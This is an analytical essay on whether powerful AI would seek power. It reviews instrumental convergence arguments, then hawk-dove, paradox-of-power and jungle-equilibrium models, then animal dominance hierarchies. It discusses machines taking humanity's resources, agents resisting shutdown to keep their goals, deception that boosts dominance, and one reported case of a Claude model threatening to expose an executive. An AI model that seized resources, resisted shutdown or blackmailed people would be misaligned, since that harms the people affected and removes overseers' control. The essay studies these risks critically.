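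A toy model of the argument is called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a digit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region with four 0s and is indifferent to a neighbouring region of four digits. It will burn the neighbouring region's digits and use the energy to turn its own 0s into 1s. If it also cares about the neighbouring region, it will turn the digits there into 1s or burn them. In both cases, the neighbouring region loses whatever pattern its inhabitants preferred.

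Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful machine would have reason to take our energy even if there were far more in space, because it could take both. They are responding to the common objection that space holds so much matter and energy that the machine would have no reason to bother with ours. In their view, it would leave our energy alone only if taking it used more resources than it yielded. They note that each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day.

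But the model treats other agents in these regions only as part of the environment, and assumes that the agent can predict what will happen when it acts there. The others don't form alliances, hide their resources or fight back, except to the extent that someone builds these responses into the resources needed to act. The model therefore explains well why a machine might want what other agents have, but it is a poor guide to whether the machine could get it.

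### Why power is hard to rank

Tarsney wanted a result that didn't depend on such specific assumptions. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick it. If the extra lotteries give the agent something better whatever its goals are, the agent is practically certain to pick that position and will even take some risk to reach it.

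Survival usually fits this pattern, because a living agent can nearly always do nothing and get the same result as a dead one. Free information fits too, since the agent can ignore it.

Most real choices aren't like that, because they open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. With three outcomes, his proof works out as follows. Imagine a committee choosing between three candidates, and a member who can have one of two privileges:

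- A veto. She rules out one candidate, and the other two have an equal chance.
- A push. The candidate she backs has a 3/5 chance, and the other two have 1/5 each.

If she would be happy with any candidate but one, the veto guarantees that she is satisfied, while the push gives her only a 4/5 chance. If she would be happy with only one of the three, her chance is 1/2 with the veto and 3/5 with the push. So the veto is better for her if she is easy to please, but the push is better if she is hard to please, and we can't usefully say which gives her more power until we know which she is.

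A third privilege would be the right to appoint whomever she likes. Both kinds of member would prefer this to the veto and the push, because it guarantees each what she wants. This is why Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more when near-absolute power is within reach. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome can bring about its favourite, so the differences between goals stop mattering. Power slightly short of absolute is almost as attractive.

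Even so, an agent has to compare what it could gain by seeking power with what it can expect otherwise. Suppose it values total success at 1 and a failed attempt at 0. If it expects 0.9 from living peacefully alongside others, it should try for absolute power only if its chance of success is above 90%, but if it expects 0.1, any chance above 10% is enough. Hard-to-please agents are therefore more dangerous than easily pleased ones of the same ability, because they have reason to try at lower odds.

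### From what is useful to what an agent will pursue

Thorstad and Gallow both object that people assume an agent will pursue something just because it would be useful. Thorstad's example is robbing a bank, which he wouldn't do. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he won't try to become one because he would rather spend the time on other things, and he might fail anyway.

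Some people reply that a superintelligent machine could acquire wealth and technology with far fewer drawbacks. Gallow says this assumes something about the machine's desires, since a drawback is just something the agent doesn't want. He is partly right, but delay and the risk of failure are bad for nearly any goal that involves getting something done, and greater ability reduces both.

Gallow goes further and doubts that resources and power belong on the list. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. These desires are about the whole course of the world, including Sia's own actions, so she might want to calculate digits of π and also dislike taking breaks from it. He proves that in any one-off choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is leaving it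 alone.

He does find that Sia is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping her current desires (at least in many simple cases) and towards actions that allow more choices later. None of these is a bias towards power in the ordinary sense. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if she survives she gets the same choice again. If she commits to a whole plan at the start, she will probably play at least once, because more of the possible plans begin that way. A bias towards having more choices is therefore different from a bias towards staying alive.

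The bias towards keeping her desires is the most worrying of the three, and Gallow accepts that it might lead Sia to resist people who want to shut her down and change her. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

I think the best reply to Gallow is that nobody would build Sia. An agent with random desires about every detail of history would be as likely to pour the coffee on the floor as to deliver it. People build machines to produce particular results, and often specify little or nothing about the means. If an agent cares about a result but not how it comes about, extra resources can help and rarely hurt, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. Gallow's coin-flip result depends on picking Sia's desires at random, which leaves us no reason to expect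 her to prefer any one outcome to another, so it doesn't apply when we know that a machine's goal is to get the coffee delivered.

But if we accept this reply, we can no longer claim to predict power-seeking while knowing nothing about the agent's goals. Gallow also describes a goal about results that gives little reason to gather anything. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing new technology or hoarding resources would just delay the milk. "Almost any goal" is therefore too strong. The argument works best for goals that are large, long-lasting and about the outside world, such as making as much money as possible.

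### Are scruples enough?

Thorstad accepts that machines will sometimes have goals we didn't intend, but he argues that small errors in those goals aren't enough to produce a machine that would disempower humanity. For example, a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless.

Thorstad discusses Russell's story of a machine that gives everyone tumours in order to test cancer drugs faster. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. A system like that may already have many of LeCun's safeguards without anyone writing them down. This is evidence that machines can understand what we mean, but it is weaker evidence about what they would do, since a model doesn't have to give anything up to answer a question. The version of Claude that threatened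 to expose an executive could presumably also recognize that blackmail was wrong.

He also objects to the way Turner and colleagues count states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would behave that way, we could easily make machines safe by offering them Dreamland. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would realise that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

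It is reasonable to choose the second answer and give up counting states. A robot that cares about coffee gets no coffee in Dreamland, whichever sheep it is counting, so it has the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid shutdown. The coffee argument relied on the robot having a goal in the world that it couldn't reach after being turned off, not on the number of states.

Turner and colleagues show that if you shuffled an agent's values, it would probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad's last objection is that this doesn't show how likely an agent is to end up with such values. He helps old ladies across the street, and although shuffling his values could make him rob them instead, that doesn't make it at all likely that he would have turned out that way. He got his values from his upbringing, and a machine may get its values in a similar way, by learning from well-chosen examples.

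Tarsney's partial answer is that if we know nothing about an agent's values, a built-in dislike of power is no more likely than a built-in liking for it, so the two cancel out and the usefulness of power still favors seeking it. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. But developers know something about what they train, and Tarsney says he isn't sure how hard it will be to train bad tendencies out.

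I think Thorstad has shown that the theorems alone can't support the argument for catastrophe, but not that machines will have scruples. Whether they do depends on training, and in particular on how reliably developers can instil restraint and check that it holds when a machine has a lot to gain.

### From gathering resources to dominating others

Even if a machine has a reason to gather resources and no scruples about doing so, it doesn't follow that it will try to dominate anyone unless three more things are true.

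First, the resource has to be rival and scarce. The machine can get a copy of a map, or electricity that nobody else is using, without anyone giving anything up.

Second, the machine needs a good enough chance of winning, which is Zador's point about retaliation. A capability advantage matters most directly for this condition.

Third, there must be no easier way to get the same thing. Some of Omohundro's critics argue that cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals too, so intelligent machines would behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that their agent would trade, but only while trading brings in more than taking by force. They think this protects people only as long as the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

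An example with two robots and one charger shows how the last two conditions interact. Suppose an hour of charging is worth 10 to the stronger robot, and fighting for it does 2 worth of damage to that robot, win or lose. If it wins with probability *w*, fighting is worth 10*w* − 2 on average. If it could instead buy the hour from its rival for 4, it would be 6 better off, so it should fight only if it expects to win more than 80% of the time.

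If the rival lowers the price to 1, buying is worth 9 to the stronger robot. Fighting is worth only 8 even if it is certain to win, so it buys. An agent can therefore have an overwhelming advantage, want the resource and have no scruples, and still have no reason to use force.

The result depends on the stronger robot losing something by fighting. Mathematical biologists have studied such losses closely, partly because they can shrink over time. A rival that has been beaten often enough may start to back down without a fight, and only then does the stronger robot dominate it in the strict sense. Once backing down is routine, the stronger robot can take the hour with almost no loss and gain nearly the full 10, so it would no longer pay even a price of 1. A machine far more capable than its rivals might be in that position from the first contest. Neither retaliation nor trade would then give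 it a reason to hold back, and the only restraint left would be whatever penalty its own objective put on taking things by force.

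## Mathematical models of conflict over resources

Whether using force is worthwhile depends largely on whether the other side resists, but the rival's choices played little part in the stronger robot's decision about whether to fight for the charger. Biologists and economists have built models in which both sides choose.

### Hawks and doves

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) wanted to explain why animals with dangerous weapons seldom use them on their own kind. In many snake species, for example, rival males wrestle without using their fangs. The accepted explanation was that all-out fighting would harm the species. Maynard Smith and Price asked instead whether restraint could benefit the individual animal.

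"The Logic of Animal Conflict" (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, with every contestant equally good at fighting. A win was worth 60 points and a serious injury cost 100. A "hawk" attacked until it was seriously injured or its opponent fled, and when two hawks fought, each lost an average of 19.5 points. A "mouse", which fled from any dangerous attack, gained 19.5 points against a hawk because it saved time and stayed unhurt. Mice would therefore spread in a population of hawks. "Retaliators", which fought dangerously only if their opponent did so first, did better. Once nearly every contestant was a retaliator, no rare alternative could outscore them, which is roughly what biologists mean by an evolutionarily stable strategy.

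Restraint was advantageous partly because victims could retaliate. Each dangerous attack had only a 10% chance of causing serious injury. Maynard Smith and Price noted that at 90% the hawk strategy would become stable, because whoever struck first would usually win before the other could strike back.

The simpler version that people now call the hawk-dove game appears in Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. The resource is worth *V* and losing a fight costs *C*. A hawk fights, while a dove threatens but retreats if attacked. The average payoffs to the contestant on the left are:

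| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (*V* − *C*) / 2 | *V* |
| Dove | 0 | *V* / 2 |

If the value of the resource, *V*, is greater than the harm from losing a fight, *C*, everyone should play hawk, meaning fight for the resource. If *C* is greater, the stable strategy is to play hawk with probability *V*/*C*. With *V* = 4 and *C* = 6, agents play hawk two-thirds of the time, and about 44% of meetings turn into fights. Game theorists call this second case Chicken, and AI researchers have since had trained agents play it.

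Equals can avoid these fights if they can see some difference between themselves, even one unrelated to strength. Suppose everyone follows the rule that whoever finds the resource first fights for it and the latecomer retreats. A latecomer that breaks the rule gets into a fight worth −1 on average, so it does better to retreat. The opposite rule, under which the latecomer wins, is just as stable in this model.

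### When one side is stronger

Real contestants are rarely equal in what Geoffrey Parker called resource-holding potential, an animal's ability to win an all-out fight over a resource. This ability depends on size, weapons and circumstances such as holding the better position. Intelligence matters in these models only if it improves the odds of winning, raises the value of the resource or reduces the losses from defeat.

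Suppose the stronger side wins a fight with probability *x* and is certain to fight. The weaker side gets nothing if it yields. If it fights, it wins *V* with probability 1 − *x* and loses *C* with probability *x*. So it should fight only if

(1 − *x*)*V* > *xC*

or, put another way, if its chance of winning is above *C* / (*V* + *C*).

With *V* = 4 and *C* = 6, the weaker side would need a better than 60% chance of winning to make fighting worthwhile. Its chance is below 50%, so it always yields, even at 49%. A tiny advantage can therefore be enough for complete dominance.

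With *V* = 10 and *C* = 2, the weaker side yields only if its chance of winning is below one in six. If its chance is 30%, fighting is worth 1.6 on average, so it fights every time, even though it expects to lose most fights. The stronger side has a much bigger advantage here than in the 49% case, yet the weaker side never yields. Predicting whether a dominance relationship will form therefore requires knowing what the agents can win and lose, as well as the size of the advantage.

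When injury is costly, a population in which the strong give way to the weak could also be stable. Suppose again that *V* = 4 and *C* = 6, but that the weaker side is certain to fight. The stronger side should then fight only if its chance of winning is above 60%, so at 55% it does better to retreat. Maynard Smith and Parker call this retreat by the stronger side the paradoxical strategy and think it is unlikely in nature. They showed that in a related contest, where one side had more to gain, a population that began by ignoring the difference would evolve towards the common-sense rule. A larger gap in strength also rules out the paradoxical strategy, since at 61% the stronger side should fight.

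### What scarcity does to the weaker side

Scarcity usually makes each unit of a resource more valuable. If *C* stays at 6 and *V* rises from 4 to 10, the weaker side needs only a 37.5% chance of winning to make fighting worthwhile. If *V* rises to 54, it needs only 10%. Scarcity therefore strengthens the motive both to take a resource and to resist losing it.

Scarcity can also make yielding worse. The basic model sets the payoff for yielding at zero, as if the loser could always look elsewhere. If the payoff is instead −*r*, the weaker side should fight whenever (1 − *x*)*V* − *xC* is greater than −*r*. When yielding is as bad as losing the fight, *r* equals *C*, and any chance of winning is enough to justify fighting. Similarly, Maynard Smith and Price found that hawk became the best strategy when retreating unhurt was as bad as a serious injury, as for an animal with only one chance to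 mate.

A stronger agent that threatens its rival's survival may therefore have to defeat the rival instead of dominating it. The stronger agent might still end up with the whole resource, so this limits dominance only in the strict sense and does little to protect the weaker agent.

### Finding out who is stronger

Agents often don't know at the start who would win. Maynard Smith and Parker imagined two rams butting heads in rounds for a prize worth 10. The stronger ram wins each round with a fixed probability, and losing successive rounds reduces a ram's payoff by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the stronger ram always wins, its rival should quit after losing the first round. If it wins 70% of rounds, a ram should hold out until it loses the third. When the rams are evenly matched, in the stable mixture 28% quit after losing the first round and the rest hold out until they lose the fourth. A wide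 gap in strength therefore tends to lead to quicker submission and less damage.

Agents can also exploit one another's uncertainty. A mane that makes an animal look bigger can help it win contests without making it any better at fighting. Maynard Smith and Parker found that such bluffs spread if opponents can't detect them. They expect most species to evolve ways of judging real strength, but in their model a bluff could sometimes survive even when detection was possible, especially if fights were dangerous. An agent that is good at deception might likewise become more dominant than its real strength would allow.

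### The paradox of power

In the hawk-dove game, the prize already exists, but people usually have to produce the things they fight over, and fighting takes time away from production. The economist Jack Hirshleifer modeled this choice between producing and fighting. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, he writes that you can win a race either by running faster or by tripping your opponent.

One might expect the strong to use their resources to get stronger still. However, Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that the poorer or smaller side often improves its relative position. Each side divides its resources between production, *E*, and fighting, *F*. All the output goes into a joint total, and side 1's share of it is

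*F*₁^*m* / (*F*₁^*m* + *F*₂^*m*)

The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of the conflict. If one side puts in twice as much fighting effort as the other, it gets twice as much output when *m* is 1 but 16 times as much when *m* is 4.

Suppose the two sides have 100 units of resources between them, each unit devoted to production yields one unit of output, and *m* is 1. Side 1's income is its share multiplied by what is left to divide:

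*F*₁ / (*F*₁ + *F*₂) × (100 − *F*₁ − *F*₂) = 100*F*₁ / (*F*₁ + *F*₂) − *F*₁

An extra unit of fighting raises the first term on the right by 100*F*₂ / (*F*₁ + *F*₂)² and uses up one unit. Side 1 should add fighting effort until the gain equals the one unit used, which happens when 100*F*₂ = (*F*₁ + *F*₂)². The same reasoning for side 2 gives 100*F*₁ = (*F*₁ + *F*₂)². Both equations hold only if each side devotes 25 units to fighting.

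This result doesn't depend on the sides' starting resources. Whether they start with 60 and 40 units or 75 and 25, they fight equally hard and split the output evenly. Taking a unit out of production shrinks the joint total by one unit no matter which side does it, so being richer gives a side no reason to fight harder.

If the two sides start with 80 and 20 units, the poorer side can't put 25 units into fighting, so it puts in all 20. The richer side's best reply satisfies 2,000 = (*F*₁ + 20)², which gives about 24.7. The richer side ends up with 55% of the output and the poorer side with 45%.

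The richer side could put much more into fighting, but it would end up worse off. If it put in 60 units, it would win 75% of the output, but only 20 units would be left to divide, so it would get 15 instead of about 31. The poorer side has little production of its own to lose and a lot to gain from its rival's, which is why Hirshleifer says poorer contenders are rationally motivated to fight harder.

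Higher decisiveness changes the result. For a start of 80 to 20, the equilibria are:

| Decisiveness *m* | Richer side's fighting | Poorer side's fighting | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income | Split of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7 | 20 | 30.6 | 24.7 | 55 to 45 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 20 | 34.6 | 15.1 | 70 to 30 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 20 | 41.8 | 7.6 | 85 to 15 |

With *m* = 4, the richer side fights only about 1.5 times as hard as the poorer side, but raising that ratio to the fourth power gives it an advantage of about 5.5 to 1. The richer side's share rises above its original 80% once *m* is a little over 3. Anything that lets a small lead settle the contest, such as a weapon that can disarm the other side in one strike, raises *m*. Good fortifications and places to hide probably lower it.

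Even at *m* = 4, the richer side ends up with far less than the 80 units it would have if each side kept what it produced, because it gets a larger share of a much smaller total. Both sides would gain from an agreement to produce and not fight, if someone could enforce it.

Trade also affects the result. *The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022) presents Hirshleifer's equations with another number, *s*, which measures how much the two sides' work complements each other and rises as trade links them more closely. The calculations above use *s* = 1. If *s* is 2 and *m* is 1, the 80–20 starting split ends at about 64–36. The poorer side now keeps more than a quarter of its resources in production, because its work makes its rival's more valuable.

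Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, took these predictions into the laboratory.

### Why the paradox may not protect the less intelligent

Hirshleifer's model is about an advantage in wealth. It assumes that a unit of fighting effort is equally effective on both sides, so it does not cover the possibility that greater intelligence makes each unit more effective.

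Lecture notes from Florida State University, *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, analyse a related contest over an outside prize of fixed value, in which one side's effort is λ times as effective as the other's. Low skill severely handicaps a side in this contest, but poverty does not. If both sides have enough resources to make the effort they want, they still put in equal effort, but the more skilled side's expected net gain is λ² times its rival's. If its effort is ten times as effective, its expected net gain is about 83% of the prize, and its rival's is less than 1%.

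Wealth matters again if the prize is large enough. In the same notes, two equally skilled nations with resources of 80 and 20 would both spend everything they had on a prize worth more than 320. Their chances of winning would then be 80% and 20%, and their expected gains would be in the same ratio. Such a prize, worth more than three times their combined resources, might be control of everything they would produce in future.

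A contest of endurance can also favour the richer side. *Resource inequality in the war of attrition* models a contest in which neither side knows how long the other can hold out. The richer side always fights, while the poorer side fights to appear richer than it is, until its resources run out. Inequality in resources then often leads to greater inequality in the outcome.

Peace is hard to reach in Hirshleifer's kind of contest because shares depend on the ratio of the two sides' forces. If one side disarms completely, the other can take everything with a tiny force. But if success depends on the difference between the forces, a tiny force gives only a tiny advantage and may not be worth the resources it uses. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) finds that a contest based on the difference has one of four outcomes, depending on the conditions: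 peace, submission, insurgency or war. Whether dominance appears can therefore depend on whether the model uses the ratio or the difference.

### Coalitions of the weak

With more than two agents, the strongest may have to face several rivals at once. Suppose three agents have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, and a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. The strongest agent can beat either of the others alone, but not both together, because their combined strength is 5. If it tries to dominate them both, it gives them a reason to combine. If its strength were 6, it could beat them even if they combined.

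This check depends on the weaker agents staying together. Each would prefer the other to take the risks, and they have to divide whatever they win. The strongest can also offer one of them a better deal. If the agent with a strength of 3 joins the strongest, their combined strength is 7 against 2, and the weakest agent has no one left to ally with.

Hausken (2012), in *The paradox and non-paradox of power for groups*, modelled agents who sort themselves into groups and then compete within their group and with other groups. A version of the paradox of power, in which all the strong agents were in a small group and all the weak ones in a large group, appeared only under fairly narrow conditions. One condition was that an advantage in fighting made little difference inside the large group. That makes sense because weak agents gain less from an alliance if its members then fight hard over the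 proceeds. Hausken describes results without the paradox as more common.

### Hobbes on equality

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in mind than in body, because prudence comes from experience, which everyone gains equally in equal time.

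He thought this equality led to conflict, because people of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, and two people who want something they can't both have become enemies. The hawk-dove game partly supports this. With *V* = 4 and *C* = 6, two equals who see no difference between them fight in about 44% of their meetings. If both know that one is stronger and follow the common-sense rule, they never fight. A clear difference in power can therefore bring peace, although the weaker side gives up the resource every time.

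Hobbes gave three causes of conflict: competition, distrust (which he called "diffidence") and glory. Glory is close to the drive claim, since some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Distrust fits the incentive claim. Someone who would be content with modest limits can't be sure that others will be, so the safest policy is to master as many people as possible before they become a threat. More than three centuries before Omohundro, Hobbes had described how an agent could seek power over others without enjoying it.

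Hobbes's premise of rough equality may not hold for machines. A program that can run as thousands of copies and pool what they learn gains experience much faster than a person, so the two would not become equally prudent in the same amount of time. His argument also does not cover a party too strong for any coalition to threaten.

### When strength decides everything

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models the extreme case of that situation. Everyone knows the ranking of agents by strength, and a stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one without any loss to itself. Agents can't form coalitions in the basic model. In the hawk-dove game, *x* is 1, so the weaker side always yields, however much it wants the resource.

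An allocation is in equilibrium if no agent can do better by taking unclaimed goods or goods held by someone weaker. An equilibrium results if the strongest agent chooses what it wants most, the next strongest chooses from what is left, and so on. Suppose four robots, ranked by strength, divide ten hours of charging time, and each can use at most four. The strongest takes four hours, the second takes four, the third gets two and the weakest gets nothing.

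Piccione and Rubinstein prove that this allocation is efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Efficiency does not make it fair, since the fourth robot still runs out of power. They wanted partly to show that efficiency is a weak reason to recommend an allocation, because economists often praise markets for being efficient.

They also give an example in which wealth has exactly the same effect as strength. One person owns all the houses and wants only gold, and merchants with different amounts of gold each want a house. The richest merchant gets their first choice, the second richest chooses next, and so on. The merchants end up with the same houses as if they had taken them by force in that order.

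The strongest agent in a jungle isn't always the wealthiest, though. If its favourite house is the one everyone else likes least, that house could have the lowest market price. But when everyone has the same tastes and the same capacity to consume, the stronger agents' goods are worth at least as much as the weaker agents'.

The weaker robots get something only because each stronger robot can use at most four hours. Without some limit on consumption, the strongest would take everything. Piccione and Rubinstein defend the limit on the grounds that people can physically consume only so much, but they agree that people's desire for wealth probably has no such limit. Under the rules of the jungle, a machine with an open-ended goal might leave nothing for the others.

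Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, note that power can take softer forms than brute force, such as seniority, charm or skill with words. A very persuasive agent might therefore rank first in power without being able to hurt anyone. But the model assumes the power ranking, so it can't be evidence that intelligence would put an agent at the top.

### Fixed goals, known strengths and no law

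The agents' goals are fixed in all these models. Natural selection can change an animal's strategy in the hawk-dove game, but not what food is worth to it, and the agents in the jungle never come to care about one another. A stronger agent that cared enough about its rival would leave the resource alone.

Hirshleifer's contenders and the agents in the jungle also know how strong their rivals are. When agents have to guess, two may each believe they are the stronger and end up in a fight neither wanted. More intelligent agents might make fewer such mistakes, but they might also be better at misleading one another.

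The basic models also leave out law. Suppose a court makes a thief return a resource worth 10 and pay a fine of 5, and catches nine thieves out of ten. Taking the resource is then worth −3.5 on average, even if the victim never resists. Hobbes thought people needed such a common power to keep them all in awe. But an agent stronger than the court and all its allies could refuse to pay.

Maynard Smith and Price gave their contestants no memory of earlier contests, so their model leaves out how one win, even a lucky one, can make the next more likely.

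## Dominance among animals

Real animals remember earlier fights, and many live with several rivals at once. Research on their ranks began with Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, a Norwegian who started recording which hens on a farm pecked which when he was ten. Some hens could peck all the others, some gave way to everyone, and he could rank the rest in between. He published these records in 1922 and introduced the term "pecking order". Two hens usually settled which was dominant at their first meeting, and Holme (2022) notes in *Universality out of order* that the dominant hen wasn't necessarily stronger, bigger or older. Schjelderup-Ebbe thought that momentary courage or luck often decided the outcome.

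### Measuring rank

Biologists still measure rank much as he did. They count how often each animal in a pair attacks or backs down, treat the usual winner as dominant, and check whether the results for all the pairs form a consistent ranking. In a linear hierarchy, the top animal dominates all the others, the next dominates all but the top one, and so on.

A linear order is unlikely to arise by accident except in very small groups. If a coin toss decided every pair in a group of *n* animals, the chance of a linear hierarchy, as Chase and Lindquist (2016) calculate it in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, would be

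*n*! / 2^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

If a coin toss decided which animal in each pair dominated the other, the chance of a linear hierarchy would be 37.5% for four animals, about 2% for six and one in ten million for ten. Yet researchers often find linear hierarchies in groups of fewer than about ten insects, fish, birds or mammals, including human children.

Contests in a perfectly linear hierarchy can be close or lopsided. Strauss and colleagues contrast a pair in which the dominant animal wins 51% of encounters with one in which it wins all of them. Biologists therefore also measure steepness, which is how sharply the chance of winning falls with each step down the ranks. Rhesus macaques have steep hierarchies with strict rules of submission, while Tonkean macaques often fight back and then reconcile.

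The steepness of dominance hierarchies is hard to compare across species, though. Spicher, Huchard and Lukas (2026), in *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups*, analysed 156 sets of records and found that measured steepness rose with the number of encounters observers had recorded. Part of an apparent difference between two species may therefore come from how long each was observed.

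Hierarchies are also less stable than a fixed ranking suggests. Chase and Lindquist describe a group of four hens whose hierarchy switched between linear and non-linear nine times in two days.

### When a resource is worth defending

Some animals fight over food and others of the same species feed side by side. Brown (1964), in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*, explained such variation in birds with two variables, competition and what he called economic defendability. A bird should defend a resource only if keeping others away gains it more than it loses in time, energy and injuries, and more than it would get by sharing. Colonial seabirds, for example, may defend only the patch they can reach from the nest, because aggression couldn't secure their food supply.

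Suppose a patch holds 100 units of food, and keeping each rival out takes 15 units' worth of effort. With two rivals, an animal that defends the patch keeps 70 units, against about 33 if all three share equally. With six rivals, defending leaves only 10 units and sharing gives about 14, so the animal should stop fighting, even if it could beat any of the six. If the same food is scattered over a wider area, so that keeping each rival out takes 40 units, sharing is better even with two rivals, because defending leaves 20 units and sharing still gives about 33.

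The socioecological model of primate societies holds that the distribution of food shapes the relationships among females. Richard Wrangham proposed it in 1980, and Carel van Schaik, Elisabeth Sterck and David Watts developed it in 1989 and 1997. When food comes in rich clumps that a few animals can monopolise, females contest it, high rank is an advantage, and steep hierarchies form. If food is scattered, or a patch is big enough for everyone, females scramble for it instead, and they get more by eating faster because fighting wastes time.

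*Cofeeding at rich clumped food patches in free-ranging dogs* (Berghänel, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in Morocco. At each of eight feedings, the dogs got one large pile of slaughterhouse waste and up to four small ones. A single dog took over each small pile almost every time, while crowds fed together at the large one. Rank and friendly relationships both affected which dogs got to feed at the large pile, but the top-ranking dogs became less aggressive as the crowd grew. Berghänel and colleagues think this was partly because there were too many rivals to drive off, and a dog that stopped to chase one lost eating time while the rest kept eating.

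A dominant animal can lose control of a resource without losing a fight. Animals also sometimes share food that one of them could easily keep. In a test with pairs of captive dogs, the two ate together peacefully from a bowl 20 cm across in 97% of trials.

The model has done worse at explaining differences between species. *Rates of agonism among female primates* (Wheeler, Scarry and Koenig, 2013) analyzed data on 44 groups from 23 species. Females clashed more often in larger groups and in species that spent more time on the ground, where rivals are easier to reach and there is no danger of falling out of a tree. Fruit-eaters did not fight more than leaf-eaters, although primatologists had long expected them to because fruit tends to come in clumps worth defending.

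This evidence against the model is weaker than it looks. Fruit was a stand-in for clumped food, which few field studies had measured directly, and the rate of fighting is a poor guide to how steep a hierarchy is, since animals in a well-established one may hardly need to fight. However, *Primate socioecology at the crossroads* (Clutton-Brock and Janson, 2012) drew on a wider range of evidence and reached a similar conclusion, that relationships among females follow a species' ancestry, life history and way of reproducing more closely than its food.

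Ravens fit the model better. *Dominance in a socially dynamic setting* reports steep hierarchies among wild ravens, which compete for food in groups whose members come and go. The researchers found equally steep hierarchies in two periods seven years apart, although only 3% of the birds they could identify were present in both. The steepness therefore probably depended more on the species and its circumstances than on a few domineering birds.

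### Whether the same animals come out on top

Resources may explain why a hierarchy exists, but not which animal heads it. Rank may simply reflect differences in ability that the animals already had. Chase, Tovey and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Individual differences versus social dynamics in the formation of animal dominance hierarchies*. They let cichlid fish form dominance relationships, separated them for two weeks so that they would forget one another, and put the same fish back together. If rank depended only on the fish's own qualities, the same ranking should have formed again.

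When fish met twice in isolated pairs, the same fish dominated both times in 94% of pairs. Within groups of four, the same fish dominated both times in only 75% of pairs, and 73% of the groups formed a different ranking the second time.

These results are sometimes taken to mean that rank in groups is a lottery, but they are a long way from that. With pure luck, half of the pairs would have repeated, and only about 4% of the groups would have produced the same ranking again, instead of 27%. We can also work out roughly how big an advantage the figures imply. Suppose every pair has a favourite with the same chance of coming out on top at each meeting. A repeat rate of 94% then means that the favourite dominates about 97% of the time, and a rate of 75% means about 85%. Company weakened the fish's individual advantages but didn't cancel them. (Both figures may be a little high, because a fish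 that lost the first time might still have been more timid two weeks later.)

Chase and Lindquist think the shape of a hierarchy comes from how animals interact in threes. If A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A, one of those relationships soon reverses and the circle becomes a line. They simulated this with only two rules: every pair interacts, and circles turn into lines much faster than lines turn into circles. The results closely matched the behaviour of real hens. Neither rule involves strength or intelligence, so the simulation always produces a top hen but doesn't explain why a particular hen ends up there.

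### Winner and loser effects

Recent winners tend to keep winning and recent losers tend to keep losing, which can turn a small difference between animals, or none, into dominance. For example, suppose two animals start out equal, and each contest raises the winner's chance of winning the next by 10 percentage points, until one of them is certain to win. The winner of the first contest then becomes dominant about 75% of the time.

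An animal whose advantage gives it a 60% chance of winning the first contest becomes dominant in about 75% of cases. If its chance of winning the first contest is 80%, it becomes dominant in 98% of cases. These effects therefore magnify a real advantage, but when the advantage is modest, they often magnify the other animal's luck instead. This happens much less often when the advantage is large.

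Winner and loser effects are less consistent in groups. In one cichlid species that Chase and Lindquist discuss, fish that had lost before lost 87% of their later contests in isolated pairs but only 59% in groups of four, which was too close to half to rule out chance. These effects do occur outside the laboratory. In *Self organizing dominance hierarchies in a wild primate population*, Franz, McLean and colleagues looked for them among male baboons at Amboseli and presented their results as the first evidence that such social processes shape hierarchies in the wild.

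### Rank by inheritance

A spotted hyena's rank can have little to do with its own ability, because cubs take their rank from their mothers. *Demographic turnover can be a leading driver of hierarchy dynamics* reports that hyenas predictably follow two rules: descendants of the same female rank together, and younger siblings rank above older ones. A young daughter of the top female can therefore outrank larger and more experienced hyenas. High-ranking hyenas also get more support from others in the clan, so a challenger may have to fight several animals at once.

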